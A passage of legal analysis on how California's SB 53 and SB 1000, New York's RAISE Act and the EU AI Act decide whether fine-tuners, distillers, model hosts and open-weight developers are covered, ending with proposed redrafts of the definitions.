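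The best argument for the cumulative reading is that the own-compute reading leaves a loophole. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but not their computation. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and hands it to a sister company, which adds another 9 × 10^25. The model has taken 1.8 × 10^26 operations, yet neither company has used more than 10^26. A judge would look for a way to close this loophole, perhaps by treating the two companies as one person. Curl worries about a more ordinary case, in which firms such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI build products on open-weight models and offer nearly frontier capabilities with little oversight. That concern gives legislatures a reason to cover these firms, but it is weak evidence that they have done so.

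A court would probably decide that B has no duties, because both the wording about what "the person has used" and the law's stated purpose support that reading. But a cautious lawyer at a company with $600 million in revenue might well advise it to assume that it does, and the compliance guide recommends roughly the same.

Curl proposes a compromise. The state would count cumulative computation, but only a company with a substantial AI development business could be a "frontier developer", so Google and Microsoft would qualify and Airbnb would not. He admits that this creates its own ambiguities. It is also harder to carry out than he suggests, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, not update the definition itself as he describes. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed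 that power to meet opponents' objections.

### What company A owes for its open model

SB 53 has no exemption for open models. To "deploy" a model includes making it available to others for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits publishing weights well. *SB 53 FAQs*, written when the bill's revenue threshold was $100 million, confirms that the duties apply whether or not a developer releases its models openly. Company A must therefore publish a transparency report, and if its revenue is above $500 million, it must also meet all the law's other requirements.

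SB 53 requires a new report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter, asks whether A must update its report when an unaffiliated third party modifies the model. A may not know about the changes, and the person who made them may be anonymous.

A frontier developer must report "[b]efore, or concurrently with, deploying" the modified version, so the duty falls on whoever deploys it. If B publishes a modified version, A has deployed nothing new and owes no report. On the own-compute reading B owes no report either, so nobody reports on it. People who want the public to know about altered open models have a reason to object to that gap, but A has no reason to complain about it.

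The duty to report incidents is less clear, because A must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and a hobbyist's altered copy may or may not be one of A's models. SB 1047's "covered model" raised the same doubt about downloaded copies. The doubt matters much less here, because A only has to report what it discovers and doesn't have to be able to stop anything.

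One kind of incident is "[u]nauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights that results in death or injury. "Unauthorized" could describe only the access or all three acts. If it describes only the access, a hobbyist's fine-tune that leads to an injury is an incident even though A's licence allowed it. If it describes all three, modification that the licence permits never counts. The second reading is much more natural, since the item is evidently about break-ins and theft.

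### New York copied the sentence

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was quite different when legislators passed it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), that version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Developers were covered only if they also met a separate $100 million spending test, which a light fine-tuner would plainly not have met, whatever the original developer had spent.

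Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but she objected in her memorandum that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She and the legislature agreed to replace most of the act with wording from California's SB 53. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

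The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats SB 53's definitions almost word for word, including the counting rule. The change was meant to make New York's law more specific, but it also brought in SB 53's ambiguity about light fine-tuning. New York's courts don't have to follow California's, so the same wording could come to mean different things in the two states.

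Three provisions differ in ways that matter for open models.

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". An openly released model that people run in New York meets this condition.

Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has duties under the act but does not face these penalties.

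The RAISE Act exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. Under the last-antecedent canon, "in New York state" would describe only the universities, so a college in Ohio could claim the exemption, though presumably nobody intended that. SB 53's definitions contain no similar exemption.

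The university exemption bears on the counting rule. Hardly any university can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so the exemption protects almost nobody on the own-compute reading, whereas on the cumulative reading it protects any university laboratory in the state that fine-tunes a very large open model. The rule against surplus words therefore favors the cumulative reading. But the exemption was carried over from the original bill, where the $100 million test already gave it little effect. Legislators seem to have included it as a reassurance, and that habit is why drafters are skeptical of the rule.

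A company that only hosts other people's models should fall outside both states' laws, because it hasn't trained anything. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's definition as excluding those who only use, host, license or build on someone else's model. It's unclear whether "build on" includes fine-tuning, but the firm's reading fits the own-compute view better than the cumulative one.

One loosely worded sentence in New York's act could be read to cover hosts. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, but the penalty for not filing applies if "any person develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" without one. The act never defines "large frontier model", and a cloud company that runs A's model for its customers does operate it. Read literally, the sentence would expose such a company to a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. But the sentence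 also describes the missing disclosure as one filed "as required by this section", and the section requires it only from large frontier developers, so a host should win a dispute over the penalty. The drafters could have avoided the question by writing "a large frontier developer" instead of "any person".

### The European answer

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and places its most demanding duties for them on those with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk once a model has taken more than 10^25 operations to train. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", the person or company that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free.

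The EU AI Act doesn't settle when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge this and set a threshold. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation.

A third of the compute used to train A's model is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. B used 10^22, which is thousands of times less, so B is not a provider. Suppose company C retrains A's model with 8 × 10^25 operations. That is 40 percent of the original compute, so C becomes a provider. Because A's model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that C's version does too, and C has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and manage its risks. For a modified model without systemic risk, the provider's duties cover only the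 modification and the data that went into it.

The Commission also deals with undisclosed computation, the problem that Curl found in the Qwen example. If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the line becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

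If A had kept its training compute secret and nobody could estimate it, C's threshold would have fallen by a factor of twenty, from 6.7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24. Customers who modify a model can therefore become providers because the original developer kept its compute secret. B would still be exempt, as would almost all ordinary fine-tuning.

The Commission's guidelines separate a model's total computation from the question of who is responsible for it, while SB 53 runs the two together. Under the guidelines, the total for a model built from existing weights includes the computation used to produce those weights. Whether the person who modified the model is responsible depends on how much computation that person added. This is similar to the reading of SB 53 that best fits its text, but the Commission stated its rule explicitly and set a numerical threshold.

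The number has a soft edge, however. The guidelines call it an "indicative criterion" for something less precise, "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". A cheap fine-tune that strips out a model's safeguards arguably changes its systemic risk a great deal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes the rule sound firmer, telling modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass one third. A developer who reads the FAQ will feel safer than one who reads the guidelines. (The guidelines also have a numbering problem. They refer readers to paragraph 60 for the one-third rule, which is in paragraph 63.)

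Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission alone enforces these duties and has committed to following the guidelines when it does. A company well below the one-third threshold therefore has little reason to fear a fine.

### What the open-source exemption covers

The EU AI Act is the only one of the three laws with a specific exemption for open models. Their providers do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about either.

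The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Company A's model was trained with twenty times the compute threshold for systemic risk, so Company A has every duty regardless of its licence. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would qualify for the exemption if it met the other conditions.

Those conditions exclude many models that people call open source. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires an extra licence once a product has a certain number of monthly users. Proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable. The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public. A provider that offers the model only on its own website counts as charging for it if the site shows paid advertisements, even when visitors pay nothing.

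A founder who uses "open source" in the loose sense of the 2024 debate could wrongly conclude that any model with downloadable weights is exempt.

### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less computation, which undermines a law that relies on a computation threshold. Suppose the student takes 5 × 10^24 operations to train and its teacher took 2 × 10^26. SB 53 counts the computation used for the student's training and later modifications but doesn't mention the teacher's, so the student is far below the 10^26 threshold.

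Curl warned that developers could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher and releasing only a distilled student. That overstates the gap a little, because training the teacher already makes the company a frontier developer. A large frontier developer would need a safety framework for the teacher and would have to report on the risks of using it internally, so it would escape only the transparency report for the student. The gap is much wider for a company that distills someone else's model, since it never trains anything above the threshold. Curl suggested that the state might need to count the teacher's computation, but admitted that it would be difficult to trace.

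According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original version of the act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. MultiState notes that the final version leaves distilled models out. This makes New York's position clearer than California's, because courts rarely read back in a clause that the legislature struck out.

The EU guidelines address this question explicitly, mostly in the distiller's favor. The teacher's training doesn't count toward the student's total, but computation spent generating private training data does. If the teacher used 2 × 10^24 operations to write the student's training examples, that would bring the student's total to 7 × 10^24, still below 10^25. Unlike California and New York, however, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities, however much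 computation it took. The Commission also treats everything a provider does to its own model after the first large training run as part of the same model's life, so a student that a company distills from its own teacher might be covered.

### The same companies under three laws

The table assumes that the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and is available in all three places. The light fine-tuner adds 10^22 operations and the heavy one adds 8 × 10^25.

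| Company | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from January 1, 2027) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer that publishes the weights | Covered, with the full duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Covered, with the systemic-risk duties |
| Light fine-tuner | Disputed, probably not covered | Same, and research at New York universities is exempt | Not a provider |
| Heavy fine-tuner | Disputed, probably not covered | Same | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
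| Host of other people's models | Not covered | Not covered, despite a loose penalty clause | Not a provider; whoever uploaded the model is |
| Distiller of somebody else's model (student at 5 × 10^24) | Not covered | Not covered | Ordinary provider, unless the Commission designates the model |

The laws differ most on companies that do heavy fine-tuning. A company that does nearly as much training as a frontier laboratory would probably fall outside SB 53 and the RAISE Act until its own training passed 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would probably have covered it through a separate threshold for fine-tuning. On the cumulative reading, SB 53 covers this company, but it also covers Airbnb, because it has no such threshold.

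### Official guidance so far

Of the three jurisdictions, only the EU has officially answered the fine-tuning question, in its guidelines. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Neither California nor New York appears to have published an interpretation of the counting rule. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could issue one, because the final act gives it rulemaking power, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office opened registration for large frontier developers on November 10, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's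 announcement named no covered company. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The office must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. If companies like Airbnb appear on it, their lawyers have chosen the cumulative reading. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, so more states may soon face the question.

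California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027. SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that let people determine before training whether the law covers them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. A cumulative compute count that depends on Alibaba's undisclosed figures would meet none of these criteria. Counting only the compute a company itself used would make coverage easier to predict and the definition simpler to apply, but outsiders would still have to rely on the company's own records.

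## The 2026 dispute over open models in California's SB 1000

SB 53 left unclear whether someone who lightly fine-tunes an open model becomes a regulated developer. In 2026 the California Legislature answered the same question for a different law, the AI Transparency Act. It passed that act in 2024 as Senator Josh Becker's SB 942, to help people find out whether a picture, video or recording came from an AI system. Providers of generative AI (systems that produce new content) must embed a "latent disclosure" in the images, video and audio their systems create, but not in text. This hidden, software-readable label gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer the public a free tool for checking the labels.

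The act took effect on August 2, 2026. Governor Newsom signed Becker's revision, SB 1000, on September 30, and it applied immediately. The most important change for open models is that SB 1000 removed the user threshold. The old law defined a "covered provider" as a person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that had over a million monthly visitors or users and that the public could access in California. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, publishes the enacted text alongside the earlier versions.

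The Legislature did this on purpose. Senate staff explained that without the threshold the duties would "also fall on those who download and modify open-source systems". Becker added that standard labels cost little compared with developing a model. That argument is good for a company that trains a model from scratch but weaker for someone who fine-tunes one in an afternoon.

Suppose a student in Oregon fine-tunes an open image model on photographs of birds and posts the result online, where 40 people download it. Until September the student had no duties under the act. Now the student must make the system label its pictures, as far as that is technically feasible, and provide a checking tool or link to a suitable one made by someone else. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a month of violations could cost $150,000.

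The new definition is broader than the old one but also clearer. Under the old one, the developer of an open model could not have been sure whether the model had passed a million users, because nobody counts the people who run downloaded weights at home.

### Sites that host model weights

AB 853, which amended the act in 2025, added a rule for sites such as Hugging Face that offer models for download. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), from January 1, 2027, these sites may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that "does not place disclosures pursuant to" the act's labelling section. SB 1000 did not change that sentence, but it rewrote the labelling section and so changed which models the ban covers.

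The definition of a hosting platform is ungrammatical. It describes a site or application that "makes available for download" either source code or the "model weights a generative artificial intelligence system by a resident of the state", whether or not "the terms of that use" include payment. The word "of" is obviously missing after "weights". The phrase "by a resident" is harder to repair, because it could belong in three places:

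- With "download". The platform is covered if Californians can download from it, which takes in almost every public site in the world.
- With "system", as in "a novel by a Californian". The platform is covered only if it offers systems that Californians made.
- With "makes available". The platform is covered only if Californians upload systems to it.

Hosting the Oregon student's model would make a site a hosting platform only under the first of these readings. The last-antecedent canon weighs against that reading because it attaches a modifier to the nearest noun, which here is "system."

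The bill's history helps more than the canon does. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* describes an earlier version as applying to websites that make generative AI systems "available for use". A phrase like "available for use by a resident of the state, whether or not the terms of that use include compensation" would be grammatical. The drafters probably replaced "use" with the words about downloading and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, which would also explain why "that use" now refers to nothing. A court would therefore very likely choose the reading about downloads. SB 1000 reprinted the definition with its errors while changing several of the definitions around it.

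The ban also applies to a "GenAI system hosting platform", although the term the act defines is "GenAI hosting platform". Read strictly, the longer term is undefined, and its ordinary meaning could include a cloud company that runs an image generator for customers without letting anyone download it. The mismatch is almost certainly a mistake, because the official digest of AB 853 has "as defined" after the longer term.

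"Knowingly" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a site must know only that it is offering a download, or also that the model adds no labels. A judge would probably require both, just as we assume that a woman who "knowingly bought a stolen bicycle" knew it was stolen. Legislators added the word late, in the amendments of September 5, 2025, which staff described in the California Legislature's *AB 853* (2025) as narrowing the bill. The same amendments dropped a requirement that the labels of hosted systems be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

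A platform can therefore wait to act until it learns about a model. One credible complaint might be enough to count as knowledge, and a cautious platform may find it easier to delete a student's model than to test it.

How much SB 1000 changed depends on how the phrase "pursuant to" is read. If it describes a type of label, the ban covers any system without such labels, whoever made it. If it refers to labels that the act requires, a platform may host a system whose maker is not required to add any. The table shows what each reading means for a platform that knows a model adds no labels.

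| Model | Maker owed labels before SB 1000 | Maker owes labels now | Platform must remove it from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model with 3 million monthly users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Student's bird model with 40 users | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model that writes only text | No | No | Only if "pursuant to" describes a type of label |

The last row is a good reason to prefer the narrower reading, since nobody proposed to ban text models from the internet. On that reading, the student's model falls under the ban because SB 1000 deletes the user threshold. Without SB 1000, the ban would have applied to platforms only for systems with over a million users.

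The penalty for a hosting platform is uncertain. The rule that counts each day as a separate violation lists covered providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, but not hosting platforms. Such a list normally excludes anyone it doesn't name, so a hosting platform that offered the bird model for a month might owe $5,000 rather than $150,000.

### Could an open licence include the required terms?

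The public dispute was about licences. Under SB 942, a provider that licensed its system had to require by contract that the licensee keep the labelling function, and had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had removed it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*).

This fits badly with open-source licences, which let anyone modify the software and don't let the developer revoke that permission. An amendment of June 9, 2026 was meant "to ensure compatibility with common licensing practices", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). Providers would have to act only against an "identifiable" licensee and would have no duty to monitor anyone. But the amendment also required every licence to include terms keeping the system in compliance as far as feasible and letting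 the provider end the authorization of a licensee who modified it out of compliance.

Two weeks later a coalition of GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model maker Black Forest Labs asked for changes. GitHub said that developers rely on open-source licences being "perpetual and irrevocable", and that a duty to revoke them would create uncertainty for everyone who builds on shared code. The coalition also thought the duty was unnecessary, because the act applies directly to people who modify and deploy a system. It preferred the approach of a European code of practice, under which a notice to later users in the documentation is enough.

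GitHub's summary left out the June limits on when a provider had to act, which makes the duty to revoke sound wider than it was. This doesn't affect the coalition's best argument, because the two compulsory terms had no such limits and had to appear even in a public licence for anonymous users.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free and open-source software, called the coalition's case "sophistry". Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, made three main arguments:

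- The generative AI systems in wide use are nowhere near open source. They are private services, and GitHub had not named a single open system that the law would block.
- Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, let distributors add terms of their own. A company could add the ones that California required.
- The GPL, a licence that makes people share modified versions on the same terms, already ends if someone violates it. It also says what happens if another legal obligation conflicts with it: the person must stop distributing the software.

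Kühn is right that a company may add terms to the MIT licence, but the result may not be an open-source licence. An unnamed reader who replied to a post by the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) explained the problem well. Under the existing law, a developer who revoked an open licence because somebody had modified the system would be breaking that licence, which allowed modification. Under the June text, the developer would have to restrict modification from the start, contrary to the Open Source Definition, a widely used test of what counts as open source. (The reader also called the provision a deliberate attack on open source. That is hard to believe of legislators who had just tried, clumsily, to make it compatible.)

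The argument about the GPL has a similar weakness. The GPL exists partly to let people change code, so removing the labelling code doesn't violate it and wouldn't trigger automatic termination. The clause about conflicting obligations might apply, but it resolves the conflict by stopping distribution. A company that wants to publish an open model is unlikely to accept that as compatibility.

The Software Freedom Conservancy nevertheless offered a template letter, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, to tell senators that the drafting had "no fatal flaws" for open source. On August 17, WITNESS (2026), an organization that helps people record and verify video evidence, wrote to Becker that it found Kühn's analysis persuasive. It asked the Legislature to keep the duty to end licences, which it described as the only tool for stopping a licensee who strips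 out the labels.

That overstates the need for the duty, because a licensee who modifies a system and offers it to the public is now a covered provider, with its own duties and daily penalties. Private use is a better argument for the duty. Someone who alters a downloaded image generator, runs it at home and posts the unlabelled pictures has not made a system publicly accessible, so the main labelling duty doesn't apply.

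### What changed on August 21

Four days after WITNESS wrote, the Assembly amended the bill again and largely adopted the coalition's approach. An analysis for the Assembly's floor vote called the result a "notice-and-cure" provision.

| | Law before SB 1000 | June 9 text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required licence terms | Keep the labelling function | Stay in compliance; provider may end authorization | None, but the provider must notify licensees of their obligations |
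| When the provider must act | It knows a licensee removed the function | It knows an identifiable licensee modified the system out of compliance | Same as June 9 |
| What the provider must do | Revoke within 96 hours | End authorization within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, end authorization or send a notice |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing it, copies included | After a notice, fix the system or stop, and report back within 96 hours |
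| Duty to monitor licensees | Not mentioned | None | None |

If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must tell the attorney general.

This change met the coalition's main objection. A developer can publish a model under an ordinary open-source licence with a notice about California law, and never has to revoke the licence. The licensee's duty to fix the system or stop using it now comes from the statute. This does not threaten open-source licensing, just as airport flight restrictions do not threaten open licences for drone software.

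The August amendment also deleted the rule on suing licensees, which contained a broken cross-reference. The rule still pointed to subdivision (c) of the labelling section, although the bill Becker introduced in February had moved the licensing rules to subdivision (b). The deleted rule had provided only for a court order and legal fees. A licensee who ignores a notice now seems to face the general penalty of $5,000 per violation, so the compromise helped providers but may have left the people who modify their systems worse off.

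Under the final wording, only a licensee that "receives a notice" has a statutory duty to stop. A provider who chooses to end the authorization need not send one, and the act no longer includes the older rule that a licensee must stop after termination. Ending the authorization, the option that sounds harsher, may therefore have weaker consequences under the act.

It is harder to say whether the licensing rules cover private users at all. The test in SB 942 was whether the modified system was still capable of adding labels. Since June, the bill's test has been whether the system "no longer complies with this chapter". But the chapter imposes no labelling duty on a private system, so an altered copy on someone's laptop arguably still complies. If so, the rules mostly affect people who are already covered providers and don't reach private users. A judge who wanted the rules to add something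 to providers' existing duties would read them to include private copies. The wording allows either reading, and nobody in the dispute seems to have raised the point.

A trailing modifier creates another ambiguity. The licensee must repair the system or stop using it, "and shall report" which it did within 96 hours of the notice. Under the last-antecedent canon, the deadline applies only to the report. The law firm alert *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) applies it to the repair as well. The ambiguity is harmless, because a licensee can't report what it did before doing it.

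### Labels on a model that users can alter

SB 1000 requires labels that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". SB 942 had qualified individual requirements with "to the extent it is technically feasible", and SB 1000 moved that phrase to the front, where it applies to the whole duty. It is unclear whether this allows developers to publish image models whose users can switch the labelling off.

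Removing a label from a picture is different from switching off the labelling function. The act's standard applies to the label, so releasing a model's weights doesn't automatically violate it. A developer could meet the standard with an open model if the unaltered system produced pictures with labels that were hard to remove. A user who disables the function gets pictures with no label to remove. The act covers that case separately, through its licensing rules and the duties of anyone who offers the altered system to the public.

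Labels that are hard to remove are difficult to make, even for closed services. The Assembly committee's staff wrote in June that screenshots, file compression and image editors can strip watermarks relatively easily. Content Credentials, the leading labelling technology according to WITNESS, tie a label to the exact bytes of a file, so cropping a picture breaks the link. WITNESS asked for a rule requiring a system that makes such an edit to add a new label linked to the old one, but the enacted text doesn't include it.

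Much will therefore depend on the feasibility phrase. It could mean that a provider who can't make a label that satisfies every requirement owes no label at all, or that the provider must make the best label it can. "To the extent" suggests a matter of degree, which favors the second meaning. Under that reading, an open developer would have to publish its model with labelling switched on and made as sturdy as current methods allow. Curl's complaint about similar wording in AB 853 also applies here, because the act doesn't say when to judge what is feasible.

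The ban is also harder to apply to hosting platforms. In some designs, a separate program adds the label after the model generates the picture, so the complete system complies but the weights alone add no label. It is unclear whether a platform that offers only the weights is offering "a GenAI system that does not place disclosures." The definition of a hosting platform treats weights as part of a system, which suggests that it is not. But if weights never counted as a system, the ban would hardly apply to the sites that the definition describes. SB 1047's drafters ran into the same confusion between models and systems.

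### Misreadings, drafting errors and policy

Few of the 2026 arguments were plain misreadings. The clearest was WITNESS's restatement of a claim by Kühn, who had written that none of the publicly deployed systems "in wide use" was close to open source. WITNESS repeated this as a claim about the systems that "this bill would actually reach". The two groups were roughly the same while the bill had its million-user threshold, but once the threshold was deleted, the bill also reached the student's bird model and similar models.

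Kühn's main example was a hypothetical open release of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, although the act doesn't require labels on text or code. He also described the companies as opposing the bill, but GitHub had asked for amendments that it said would preserve the bill's objectives, and the Legislature's analyses recorded no opposition in June or August.

The faulty definition of a hosting platform and the mismatched name are drafting errors on any reading, and the treatment of systems that produce only text probably is too. The act's definition of generative AI includes text, so the makers of these systems are covered providers, and every covered provider must offer a tool for checking images, video and audio. Read literally, the act requires a hobbyist who releases a small text model to provide a tool for recognizing pictures that the model can't make. The threshold had confined this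 problem to a few large companies. SB 1000 also deleted the definition of "latent" but still uses the word, which does no harm because its ordinary meaning is close enough.

Even perfect drafting would not resolve some other disagreements. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill made developers police their customers, and wanted an exemption for business uses. The final text gives licensees duties of their own but contains no such exemption. WITNESS argued that if some AI content carries labels and some doesn't, people will learn that labels are unreliable. That is a serious argument for covering small developers, but it has to be weighed against the cost to a student with 40 users. The public dispute focused instead on the licensing clause. GitHub's announcement, Kühn's essay and WITNESS's letter all discussed that clause at length, and none of them objected to the deletion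 that brought the student under the law.

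## How to write a definition whose reach is read correctly

A sentence or two would have fixed most of the drafting faults in these laws. Nobody has tested the rewrites below on readers, so the evidence for them comes from the reading experiments and the problems the original wording caused.

### Lists and conditions

The simplest repair is to repeat a qualifier in every item it should limit. SB 1047's final text required developers to protect "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer", and "controlled" could apply to both items or only to the derivatives. The protections also had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", but in AGORA's copy of the bill 24 words separate "protections" from the phrase about appropriateness. A hasty reader could think that the derivatives had to be appropriate. A rewrite would be:

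> The developer shall protect each of the following against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification:
>
> (1) The covered model, if the developer controls it.
>
> (2) Each covered model derivative that the developer controls.
>
> The protections must be appropriate to the risks.

This settles what "controlled" limits. "Appropriate" stays vague, which is a matter of policy.

Once drafters repeat a qualifier in one list, its absence from another looks deliberate, so they have to check the whole bill. The final bill repeated "controlled by a developer" in the shutdown list but not in this duty, so a lawyer could have argued that the two were meant to differ. When a qualifier should limit only one item, it is easier to put that item first, as a reader's comment on Adams Drafting suggests. In "students with a library card, teachers and nurses," it is clear that only the students need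 the card.

Conditions also need separate numbers. In SB 1047's definition of a derivative, the fine-tuning had to use computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Numbering the two tests shows what the drafters probably meant:

> A fine-tuned copy of a covered model is a covered model derivative if at least one of the following is true:
>
> (A) The fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations or fewer.
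>
> (B) The fine-tuning cost $10 million or less.

The words "at least one" matter because nearly every real fine-tune is both small and cheap. It therefore meets both conditions, and a reader who took "either" to mean "one but not both" would leave it out. In the experiments, most lay readers did not give "or" its legal meaning. SB 1047's June shutdown list also shows that numbering the items doesn't fix a list introduced by the wrong word, which in that case was "any".

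A shorter version is even better: "A fine-tuned copy of a covered model is a covered model derivative unless it is itself a covered model." It has no thresholds to copy wrongly, and every fine-tuned copy of a covered model falls into one of the two groups. Readers have to look up "covered model", so that definition should be easy to read.

It wasn't. The final text described a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds" $100 million, and put the method of calculation in the same sentence. People kept losing half of this test. Li's article treated the two numbers as alternatives, and the governor's expert report left one out. Moving the cost out of its relative clause gives:

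> An AI model is a covered model if both (A) training the model took more than 10^26 operations and (B) those operations cost more than $100 million. The developer shall calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing on the day training began, and may use a reasonable estimate of that price.

The last sentence settles a small ambiguity. For new models, the phrase "as reasonably assessed by the developer" came at the end of the sentence, where it could describe the cost, the prices or the date when training started. For fine-tuned models, the drafters put it right after "cost". Drafters who split the sentence have to decide what the developer may estimate. The drawback is that one sentence becomes four, which gives later amendments more places to introduce errors.

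### Who must comply

A founder or a student reading a bill mostly wants to know whether it applies to them. SB 53 makes that hard to find out. Counsel Stack, which reproduces the law as codified, lists twelve definitions in alphabetical order. "Frontier developer" is the eighth, although the third already uses it. The definition requires a person to have used enough computing power to "meet the technical specifications found in subdivision (i)", and subdivision (i) contains the disputed rule for counting computation. A section placed before the definitions could answer the question directly:

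> This chapter applies to a person who has used more than 10^26 operations to train a foundation model. It also applies to a person who has started training a foundation model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the operations that the person and the person's affiliates use at every stage of training. It does not include operations that anybody else used.

A company that lightly fine-tunes an open model can tell from this definition that it has no duties, without knowing how much computation the original developer used. Counting affiliates together stops sister companies from dividing one large training run between them.

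Unlike the earlier rewrites, this one may change the law, because it adopts the own-compute reading, which is probably right but has not been confirmed by any court. A legislature that wanted to cover fine-tuners would need different wording, but it would at least notice that it had a choice.

### Saying what the law does not require

Committee staff put their 2024 assurance about the kill switch in an analysis that few worried readers would have seen. The bill could have included it:

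> This chapter does not require a developer to be able to shut down a copy of a model that the developer does not control.

Ordinary readers tend to fill a law's gaps with duties that seem to fit its purpose, as most of Chen's participants did with the animal-feed label. A sentence saying that the law doesn't impose such a duty prevents this. But readers may take a list of things the law doesn't require as complete and assume that it requires everything else. Interest groups will also ask drafters to add sentences for their own concerns. Drafters should therefore include such sentences only for misreadings that people have made or that a test has turned up.

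California did something similar for open-source software. The Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, and to pass an age bracket to apps. On May 11, 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, objected that most open-source projects are run by volunteers and small nonprofit teams, unlike the large platforms legislators had in mind. Later that month the Assembly added an open-source exemption to AB 1856, a bill amending the act. EFF still opposed the bill but quoted the exemption in full and called it a "definite win for open-source developers". Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 10.

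The exemption describes licence terms that let a recipient copy, redistribute and modify the software, rather than using the disputed label "open source". Anyone can check whether a licence has those terms. But EFF pointed out that the exemption sits under the definition of "operating system provider", so its effect on open-source apps is unclear, and the Legislature enacted the sentence unchanged.

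The other fault is that the exemption applies to people, not products. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), excludes any person who "distributes an operating system or application" on such terms. Read literally, this means that a company selling phones with a closed operating system is not an operating system provider at all if it also gives away one open-source calculator app. A court would surely reject that reading, but better wording would avoid the question: "A person is not an operating system provider with respect to an operating system that the person distributes under these terms."

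### Examples and a coverage table

Drafting manuals recommend examples and explicit exceptions, as Sun and colleagues note, because they prevent disputes at the margins. They also cite an international standard on terminology under which a list of instances can't serve as a definition. An example should therefore follow a rule and not replace it. For SB 53's counting rule, it might read:

> Example: Company A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Company B, which is not A's affiliate, uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune a copy. This chapter applies to A but not to B.

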